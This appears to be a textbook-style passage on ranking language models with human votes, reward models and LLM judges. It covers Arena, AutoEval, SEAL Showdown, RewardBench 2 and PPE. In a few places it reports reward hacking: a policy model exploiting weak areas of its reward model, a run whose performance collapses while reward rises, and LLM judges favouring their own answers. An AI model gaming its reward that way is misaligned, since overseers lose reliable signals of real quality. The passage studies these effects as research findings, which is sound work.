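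Suppose tenants choose between a brief answer, a warm one and a thorough one. A third of them rank the answers brief, warm, thorough. Another third rank them warm, thorough, brief, and the rest thorough, brief, warm. Two-thirds then prefer brief to warm, two-thirds prefer warm to thorough, and two-thirds prefer thorough to brief. Each tenant is consistent, but no set of three scores can reproduce the votes. The model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. More votes would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting the prediction. Comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair would reveal the problem.

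A single scale also averages over subjects. In the LLM-judged comparison of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python games and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of about 600 and 20 points. The overall gap between the models therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and it could badly mislead someone who wants film recommendations.

Fitting all the votes at once also assumes that the models stay the same. Companies can change a model without changing its public name, so Chiang and colleagues began to rate versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts the older version would earn 57% of the points against the newer one. The researchers weren't sure that the newer version was worse, because most of the votes for the two versions came from different periods, and the visitors or their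 prompts might have changed.

### Reward models, LLM judges and rubrics

Developers can automate the comparison with a scalar reward model, an LLM judge, or an LLM judge given a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

| | Scalar reward model | LLM judge | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and one answer | Instructions, a prompt and usually two answers | The same, plus written criteria |
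| Output | One number | A verdict, often with an explanation | A verdict or marks, guided by the criteria |
| Main cost | Preference pairs and training | Generating text for every judgment | Writing the criteria as well as judging |
| Typical failure | Unexplained scores; errors on unfamiliar kinds of answer | Verdicts that depend on the order of the answers | Missing or rigid criteria |

Once trained, the reward model is the cheapest evaluator to run. Ranking ten answers takes ten scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 judgments, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But a reward model gives no reason for its score. If it gives answer A in the tenant example a 2.1, a developer can't tell from the number whether the model is rewarding the answer's confident tone, its brevity or its mistaken claim about the law.

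Developers can change an LLM judge's standards by editing its instructions. A widely used prompt from the MT-Bench evaluation lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as factors to consider, and has the judge explain its comparison before choosing one answer or declaring a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, though these may still influence the judge.

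The Bradley–Terry formula can account for order by adding a bonus to the score of the answer shown first. Suppose answer A's true lead is 0.3, which means it should win 57% of the time, and the judge adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. A then wins 69% of the time when it is first and 45% when it is second. Averaging the two orders gives 57% again, so running every comparison in both orders removes most of this bias, but it doubles the number of judgments. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to 0 is a common way to make its verdicts more repeatable, but it does not remove the bias. Scalar reward models do not have this bias because they score each answer separately, and neither do LLM judges that rate one answer at a time.

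Whether LLM judges or trained reward models are more accurate depends on what they have to predict. The textbook reports that LLM judges tend to trail trained reward models on tests of reward models. In Malik and colleagues' results, however, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77.2%, compared with 76.7% for the best trained reward model. The judge was much better at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter (55.3% against 37.2%), but worse at spotting answers that strayed from the question (86.7% against 95.4%). These tests mostly have a correct answer. For its own votes, which have none, Arena found that the reward model behind its AutoEval scores predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5. A model trained on millions of votes can learn what Arena's visitors like, while a general judge has to guess.

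A rubric lets people set the standard without judging every answer. For the tenant's question, it might require an answer to ask where the tenant lives, suggest requesting an itemised list of deductions, and avoid promising the money back. Answer B meets all three criteria and A meets none. But an answer that met all three and also invented a legal deadline would get full marks, because the rubric has no criterion for that.

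Some developers have a language model write a new rubric for every prompt, which can make the judge less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-8B chose correctly on 57.0% of *RewardBench 2* cases without a rubric and 50.6% with one it wrote itself. For the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rubric made almost no difference (68.3% and 68.7%). In a sample of Qwen's failures, 34% involved missing criteria and 24% involved rigid or irrelevant criteria. The researchers attribute these problems mainly to writing the rubric before seeing the answers, when it is hard to know which differences will matter. Their criticism doesn't apply to rubrics that people write for a particular benchmark.

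Yue and colleagues instead gave the judge one reusable set of instructions for each subject area, which a language model had developed from 100 cases with known answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 70.5%. Some of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's conventions. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 70% to 93%, and the correct choice on those questions is always the one answer that refuses. A judge could learn that rule from a few dozen examples without getting better at recognising when a refusal would help the person asking.

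## Ranking language models by votes and by reward models

Suppose the tenant takes the deposit question to Arena. In Battle Mode, two anonymous models answer side by side. The tenant reads both answers, can ask a follow-up question, and votes. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site then reveals the models' names and draws two new models for the next round. Visitors can also choose which models to talk to, but votes in those chats don't count towards the ranking because people can see the names.

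Arena's text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Images, video, code and search have separate leaderboards. In June, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is about one vote for every nine conversations.

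### From a vote to a place on the leaderboard

Arena discards some votes before it fits the scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists filters for answers that reveal which model wrote them, duplicate votes, and people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the leaderboard. Developers can also test unreleased models privately. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes.

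A thousand votes give a model's rating a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way, even if none of the votes are ties and the opponents' ratings are known exactly. In November the top ten text models were within 26 points of one another. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model, which corresponds to an expected score of 51% in direct comparisons between the two.

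Arena publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. Suppose a model is sixth with a score of 1,504 and an interval from 1,498 to 1,510. If two models' intervals lie entirely above 1,510, its best possible rank is third. If 13 models, including those two, have intervals that reach above 1,498, its worst possible rank is fourteenth. Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

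Some models appear in far more battles than others, partly because Arena shows new and leading models more often, and this can distort a ranking. The University of Michigan's *Why AI leaderboards are inaccurate and how to fix them* (2025) describes tests in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. With uneven numbers, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena now gives more weight to battles involving models with fewer votes. This evens out the models' influence on the fit, but a model with few votes still has a wide interval.

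Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from people who never entered Battle Mode. It interrupts 10% of its ordinary chats with a battle between two randomly chosen models. These battles start partway through a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. They also brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena estimates both effects in the Bradley–Terry fit and removes them from the scores.

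### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. It was designed from the start to collect votes by interrupting people while they use models. The voters are contributors to Outlier, the platform where Scale recruits people for AI training work. They get free use of leading models through an app called Playground, which occasionally asks them to compare two answers. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voting is voluntary and unpaid.

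Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons that appear while users are doing their own work. Each comparison shows one answer from the model the user was already talking to and one from a challenger, without naming either model. Users can skip the comparison before they see either answer. After a vote, the conversation continues from the chosen answer, so a careless vote slightly inconveniences the voter.

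Scale also knows much more about its voters than Arena does. It verifies each person's identity and allows only one account per person. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) criticises other public leaderboards for relying on hobbyists. Casual users, with fewer than 20 comparisons each, cast 95.3% of Showdown's votes. But the voters' median age is 31, and 89% have attended or are attending college. People who sign up for AI training work may also judge answers differently from people who have never done it.

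Most of their prompts are conversational. Only 12.4% involve coding and 4.0% reasoning, and this mix affects which models do well. Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second with a version that thinks longer before answering, and ranked above it once Scale adjusted for style and loading time. Extended thinking helped on difficult prompts, but there were too few of them to change the overall result.

By March 2026, Scale AI had about 7,400 to 24,000 votes for each of 26 models. GPT-5 ranked 24th, while GPT-5 Chat, a version made for conversation, ranked eighth. Scale called GPT-5's low rank surprising and examined whether thinking effort, the type of task or the setting could explain it. Scale's ranks are more generous than Arena's because a model's rank counts only the models that are clearly better than it, which is equivalent to the best rank in Arena's range.

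### AutoEval

Both leaderboards have to wait for people to vote. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score while the votes come in. A reward model votes in people's place. Arena trained it on millions of comparisons from live voting. Rating a new model takes four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts from live battles, together with the answers that other models gave.
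2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the two originals. For the tenant's question, answer A might stay, with a new answer B from the model under test.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability. With scores of 2.1 for A and 1.4 for B, A gets 0.67 of a vote and B gets 0.33.
4. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on all the other models and calculates the Arena score in the usual way.

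The rating scale comes from human votes, and the reward model is used only to place the new model on it. For example, if every opponent is rated 1,450 and the new model's fractional votes average 0.58, that average corresponds to a 56-point lead, so the new model's rating is about 1,506.

This works only if the differences between scores are the right size as well as in the right direction. If the reward model doubled all its scores, it would still order every pair of answers the same way. But the tenant's answer A would get 0.80 of a vote instead of 0.67, and a new model slightly better than its opponents would appear much better.

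AutoEval produces a score in less than an hour, while human votes take days. Arena labels the score as AutoEval's and updates it once enough people have voted. Arena uses the same method for image generation, code and prompts that include images.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. The rank correlation between these scores and the live scores was above 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Most of the AutoEval scores were well within the live scores' confidence intervals. In a separate check on pairs from more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs whose live scores were more than 10 points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart.

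A ranking can have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the correct one and still put many neighbouring models in the wrong order. If you reverse the order within each group of four in a list of 40 models, so that the fourth model comes first and the eighth comes fifth, the new list still has a correlation of 0.981 with the original on Spearman's measure, the most common one. Models that differ widely in strength are easy to put in order, and they raise the correlation.

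Cheaper methods also correlate highly with human preferences. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, asked language models to judge contests between other models and measured how consistently each judge picked the same winner. This consistency had a 91% correlation with the judge's own rating from human votes. *Auto-Arena*, in which a committee of LLM judges decides contests between 15 models, reports a 92.14% correlation with human preferences. The studies covered different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a ranking is easy to recover without new votes.

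The head-to-head results are more informative because they show where AutoEval becomes unreliable. In November's top ten, neighbouring models were at most eight points apart, so AutoEval's 90% figure applies to none of those pairs, even though the top of the leaderboard is where readers most want to know which model is ahead. Even with live human votes, Arena regards models within five points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

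### Why a good ranking can come from poor predictions

The same reward model does much worse at predicting individual votes. It still does better than LLM judges, but no predictor could get close to 100% accuracy because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best strategy is to predict A every time, which is wrong for 40% of voters. Even the graduate students who rechecked Arena battles sometimes disagreed with each other.

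A ranking depends only on the vote totals, so an evaluator's errors on individual votes can cancel out if they go in both directions. Suppose models X and Y answer 10,000 prompts, and voters prefer X on 5,500 of them. Two evaluators each get 3,000 of these votes wrong. One makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model the voter chose. The other overrates Y's style, perhaps its confident tone, so more of its mistakes favour Y.

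| | Even errors | Errors favouring Y |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for X wrongly given to Y | 1,650 | 2,000 |
| Votes for Y wrongly given to X | 1,350 | 1,000 |
| Total for X, out of 10,000 | 5,200 | 4,500 |
| Accuracy on single votes | 70% | 70% |
| Model ranked first | X | Y |

Both evaluators are 70% accurate, but only the one with even errors ranks the models correctly. An evaluator with even errors that was right only 60% of the time would also rank them correctly, giving X 5,100 votes.

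The number of prompts matters because errors cancel only approximately in a small sample. With 100 prompts, the evaluator with even errors would rank X behind Y about a third of the time, but with 10,000 it almost never would. Adding prompts doesn't help the evaluator that favours Y, because it only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

Errors that are equally likely in either direction reduce X's share of the votes from 55% to 52%. Counting the reward model's predicted probabilities as fractional votes can avoid this. If X receives an average of 0.55 of a vote per comparison, the total is right even though many individual predictions are wrong. This requires the probabilities to be accurate on average for each model, which they would not be if the reward model favored Y's style.

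Some errors favour one model. Arena found in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those answers. AutoEval's reward model writes no answers, so it can't favour its own, but it could still misjudge a new model whose style is unfamiliar. If a model began every legal answer by asking where the user lives, and few models in the training data had done so, the reward model might score it too low on thousands of prompts.

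Human votes on some of the same prompts would reveal such a bias and let Arena correct for it. But for the correction to work well, the evaluator would again have to predict single votes well. With either evaluator in the table, 1,000 human votes combined with any number of automatic ones would be only about as informative as 1,200 human votes.

### Agreement with voters

Arena's test is good evidence that AutoEval can predict how a model will rank on Arena, at least for models released within about three months of the training data. It is not evidence that higher-ranked models do people more good. Suppose most voters choose answer A in the tenant example because they believe its false claim that the landlord has no right to the money. A reward model trained on their votes learns to score such answers highly, so its predictions would closely match the live votes even though the advice is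 wrong.

Votes may not reflect how much an answer benefits people when it contains factual errors. Arena has begun to measure these errors separately, and in July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that accounts for the accuracy of answers as well as people's preferences.

All the figures on AutoEval's performance come from Arena, which funds itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026, annualized revenue from these sales had reached $100 million. Arena recommends AutoEval for important decisions about which models to use, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting the scores. Outsiders can audit part of the process because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. They can also save a model's AutoEval score on launch day and compare it with the live score that later replaces it.

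That comparison will need repeating, because Arena reports that people's preferences keep changing. It trains on old votes for their breadth and stability and on recent ones to reflect current preferences. Rising standards, like those Chen and colleagues found among Arena's voters, lower people's opinion of both answers and can leave a ranking intact. But if people came to prefer shorter answers, a reward model trained on last year's votes would score every concise new model too low, and those errors would not cancel out when models are compared.

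The language models also fail in obvious ways less often than they used to, so small differences decide more battles. A reward model's accuracy in predicting single votes could therefore fall even if it were no worse at spotting a given mistake.

### Choosing checkpoints, data and single answers

Developers also use reward models to make choices that don't appear on any leaderboard, such as choosing between checkpoints, which are copies of a policy model saved at different points in training. This is a ranking problem, so random errors cancel over many prompts, as do biases that affect the checkpoints equally. If two checkpoints write equally long answers, a reward model that overrates length gives both the same advantage. But if training has made one of them wordier, the bias will raise its score, which will look like progress.

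Shortlisting models is easier than finding the single best one. Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick promising candidates from a large pool and then putting those to a live vote. If a developer keeps five of 40 candidates, ranking the best model in third place does little harm because that model still makes the shortlist.

Filtering training data with a reward model is riskier. A developer might draw several answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one as an example for the next model to imitate. Random scoring errors make the examples somewhat worse, but if the reward model consistently scores confident answers higher, the next model learns to favor them too. Developers also sometimes drop preference pairs where the reward model's scores strongly contradict the annotator's choice. This removes careless choices, but it can also remove honest ones by people with unusual tastes.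 In either case, scores are safest for comparing answers to the same prompt.

Accuracy on individual comparisons matters most when a reward model picks one answer to show a user, as in best-of-N. Arena's router, Max, makes a similar decision when it sends each prompt to the model it rates as most capable for that prompt. Each user sees only the chosen answer, so errors don't average out as they do when ranking models over many comparisons. If a reward model chooses the better of two answers 70% of the time, three users in ten get the worse one. Drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one is good, but also the chance that the reward model badly overrates one. A reward model that ranks 40 language models almost perfectly can still choose the worse answer for a particular user.

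## Testing whether a reward model can be trusted

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy model with it and see whether the answers improve, but this is slow and expensive. Each reinforcement learning run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs, whereas scoring an average 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, took about eight minutes. Developers therefore mostly test reward models on fixed sets of answers and hope that the results carry over to training.

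### Agreement and correctness

A test can check whether a reward model agrees with people's choices or whether it picks the correct answer. Suppose a tenant asks about a landlord's rights, and most voters prefer answer A, but a lawyer finds that answer B is correct. The reward model gets a point for scoring A higher in a test of agreement, and for scoring B higher in a test of correctness.

Tests of agreement with voters can use any question, but a reward model scores higher on them when it repeats the voters' mistakes. Tests of correctness avoid this problem, but they only work for questions where someone can establish the right answer, and they leave out much of what people care about, such as tone.

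A reward model can do well at matching human votes and badly at identifying correct answers, or the reverse. Frick and colleagues included a crude baseline that nearly always picks the longer answer. It matched 59.8% of Arena votes, slightly more than the 59.1% matched by OffsetBias, a trained reward model. But OffsetBias told correct answers from incorrect ones 64% of the time, while the baseline did so only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

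### RewardBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a good answer and a bad one, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In some pairs, one answer is a working program and the other has a bug. A reward model is scored on how often it rates the good answer higher. Lambert and colleagues left open how well this score predicts success in RLHF.

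Frick and colleagues designed Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to test whether a reward model can be trusted. The first part measures how well the reward model agrees with human preferences, using 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people on answers from 20 strong language models. The second part measures how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, using 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts that the model almost always got right or wrong. Because all 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger one.

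The researchers then trained language models with nine popular reward models, all of which had done well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored these answers, and the highest-scoring one became the "chosen" answer in a preference pair, with another of the 16 as the "rejected" one. The researchers trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable without scoring any new answers during training. The nine copies and three unmodified Llama models were on Arena for six days in September 2024 and received 12,190 votes.

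| Reward model used for training | Share of human votes predicted | Rank correlation with human ranking of 20 models | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
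| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced a model clearly better than the original. Another four each produced one that scored slightly lower than the original, within the margin of error. One of these four reward models was by far the largest in the experiment, with 340 billion parameters.

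A reward model's accuracy on single human votes was the best predictor of the final Arena scores. Its ability to rank whole language models, which is the ability used for a leaderboard, had almost no correlation with those scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models in nearly the same order as people did, but it was the worst of the nine reward models at predicting single votes, and training with it did not help. Errors on single votes can cancel out in a ranking, but DPO uses every wrongly ordered pair as a training example.

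Accuracy on the correctness tests also predicted the Arena scores, though less well, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. A reward model's accuracy in its worst categories of prompt predicted the Arena scores better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation that reached 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the results, so reward models that scored higher on the benchmark tended to produce models that people liked less. This doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign. All nine reward models were near the top of the benchmark, and a test that separates good models from bad ones can still fail to rank the good ones. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found that scores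 on the first and second versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves.

The positive results are uncertain too. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics on the same nine models, so the best metric probably looks better than it would on new reward models. And they trained only one policy model, with a method that never scores the new answers the model learns to write.

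### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 tests correctness in six domains. In five of them, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and gets a point only if it scores the one correct answer highest. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with AI models and were previously unpublished, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Who or what checked it |
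|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is wrong | A majority vote of models' answers, then the researchers |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request it should refuse | GPT-4o with a rubric; the researchers checked half |
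| Focus | 495 | It strays from the question | The researchers checked the method, not every answer |
| Ties | 102 | It isn't one of several correct answers | The researchers |

The Ties domain uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. For example, "red" might score 5, "violet" 4 and the other colours somewhere in between, while the highest-scoring wrong answer, "brown", scores 2.5. The gap is 1.5 and the spread is 1, so the model passes both parts. If "red" scored 7, the spread would be 3, and the model would fail the second part because it favoured one correct answer too strongly.

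Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because the questions are harder and partly because the format changed. A model must now score the correct answer above three wrong answers instead of one, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that scores the correct answer above each wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

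The best score in the original 2025 RewardBench 2 results was 77.2. *Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), compares 21 reward models on several benchmarks, and the best RewardBench 2 score among them is 78.2. Most of those models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

RewardBench 2 still separates weak reward models from strong ones, since scores in this comparison go down to 45.5, but it is much less useful for choosing among the best. The final score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties questions count as much as the 495 Focus questions. Because some domains have so few questions, sampling error alone is about two points either way. Eight models in the 2025 results scored between 75.3 and 77.2, so their order could easily change with a new set of questions.

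Scores on the benchmark are even closer to the maximum when each question has only two answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this format in *R-Align*. General models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored above 90%, and a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 85%.

A high score on RewardBench 2 also doesn't guarantee a high score on PPE, as these examples from Wang and colleagues show:

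| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 62.8 | 60.3 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B is near the top on RewardBench 2 but barely better than guessing on PPE, even at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Part of the reason may be that the two benchmarks get their wrong answers from different sources. PPE uses mistakes that language models made while trying to answer correctly. Many of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 come from models that the researchers told to make subtle errors or gave a slightly altered question. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with natural factual errors, the kind a policy model makes in training, than with these deliberate ones.

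### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how it will do in best-of-N sampling, where it is used to pick the best of several answers to a prompt. Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of the 16. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

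The experiment's setup favours a high correlation. The reward models ranged from very weak to very strong, and the researchers deliberately chose a weak language model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many answers right that the reward model's choice among them mattered less. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer choosing between two good reward models for a strong language model.

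For reinforcement learning, the benchmark is a much poorer guide. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured its average score on nine tests. The score was 54.1 before training. These are five of the 17 results:

| Starting model for the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
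|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking the best of 16 answers, yet training with it barely improved the policy model. This reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy model came from the Tulu line. Policy models trained with the two other reward models that started from Llama Instruct also did poorly, scoring 55.8 and 56.4 after PPO. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not close the gap.

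Nine reward models matched the policy model in both lineage and training prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policy models they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark could identify very bad reward models, since three others with scores of 42 or less produced worse results. Above that level, a higher score made no visible difference. But the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so these figures would not show whether some policy models got worse with further training.

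Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, so a shared base model is apparently not enough. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the model they started from, but they did not show that this causes the poor results.

The evidence for this model-family effect comes from only three mismatched reward models and one policy model, and the earlier Arena experiment doesn't fit the pattern neatly. In that experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward improved a policy model from a different family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did not, even though it shared the policy model's family. However, the experiment used DPO, in which the reward model scores only answers from the starting model, as in best-of-N. In PPO, the reward model has to score whatever the policy model learns to write, so a mismatch might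 matter more. Until someone tests more combinations, a developer using PPO has good reason to start the reward model from the policy model's lineage, but can't assume that this will be enough.

### Why accuracy can fail to predict training results

Several more recent studies have found the same gap between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy model it trains, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score of three reward models but produced the policy model that scored lowest on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores reflected the quality of reward models fairly well overall, but that a higher score did not always lead to better results after RLHF, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.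 A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy model towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

One reason for the gap is that accuracy counts every error equally, although some errors affect training far more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. In the simplest case, each training step pushes an answer up or down by

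push = (probability of the answer) × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward covers all the answers the policy model might give, weighted by their probability. An error in an answer's reward therefore has little effect if the policy model almost never gives that answer. The error is also usually harmless if the reward stays below the average, because training will make that answer rarer anyway.

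Some errors even speed up training by keeping the policy model from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose it gives the tenant an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 29% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time, and that the correct rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.46. Training pushes the model toward an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That push is 0.29 × 1.26 = 0.37 for the mediocre answer and only 0.01 × 1.46 = 0.015 for the excellent one. Training with accurate rewards therefore makes the model give the mediocre answer nearly every time, and it can keep doing so for a long time.

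Now suppose the reward model also wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, so only the excellent answer gets a positive push, and the policy model moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can grow without limit as the excellent answer becomes rarer at the start. In an accuracy test, the same mistake would only lower the reward model's score.

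The opposite mistake, scoring a common bad answer as mediocre, can stall training on that answer even though the excellent one still has the highest reward. Whether an error helps, hurts or makes no difference depends on how often the policy model gives each answer, which a benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't take into account.

Shang and colleagues used this theory to design a version of accuracy that ignores errors on answers scoring below the policy model's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four small policy models, using another reward model in place of human judgment to measure improvement. The new measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4, and negative in some settings, so harmless errors explain only part of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the results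 of training with it.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, a general model, with RRM-32B, which its developers trained specifically as a judge. Both write out their reasons before choosing between answers, and their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE. The researchers then used each judge to train the policy model Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B, even though the reward kept rising.

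The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On RewardBench 2, the reasons did not match the reference for 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 20% of Qwen3-14B's. For the tenant's question, for example, a judge might choose answer B because it has bullet points, when the important difference is that answer A makes a false claim about the law. Either reason leads to the right choice on this pair, but a policy model trained with that judge could earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a false answer.

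Across the judges in the study, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy model's final performance. Counting a choice as correct only if the reasons also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96.

The difference is striking, but it comes from about seven judges. Most of them had similar accuracy, which makes a high correlation with accuracy hard to get, and the one collapse could account for much of the correlation with matching reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote or compiled the reference explanations that it used for grading. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy model, which may explain part of its success. Developers can't apply the method directly to a scalar reward model, because it gives no reasons. They would have to change one feature of an answer at a time, such as its formatting, and see whether the score changes.

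### What to test before relying on a reward model

The right test depends on how a developer plans to use the reward model. A developer who wants to rank language models can test the reward model as Arena tested AutoEval, against human votes on models released after the reward model's training data ended.

To test a reward model for best-of-N, the developer should take prompts from the developer's own users, sample answers from the language model that will be used in practice, and check the ones the reward model picks. N should be as large in the test as it will be in use. On PPE's coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. This overoptimisation might not show up in a test with only four answers.

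Before a full reinforcement learning run, a developer can score a sample of the policy model's own answers to see whether the rewards differ enough to learn from. The developer can then do a short trial run, and should judge its results using people, checkable tasks or a different evaluator, because problems may not show up in the reward, as with RRM-32B. If the top reward model on a benchmark comes from a different model family than the policy, Malik and colleagues recommend copying its training data and settings rather than using the finished reward model.

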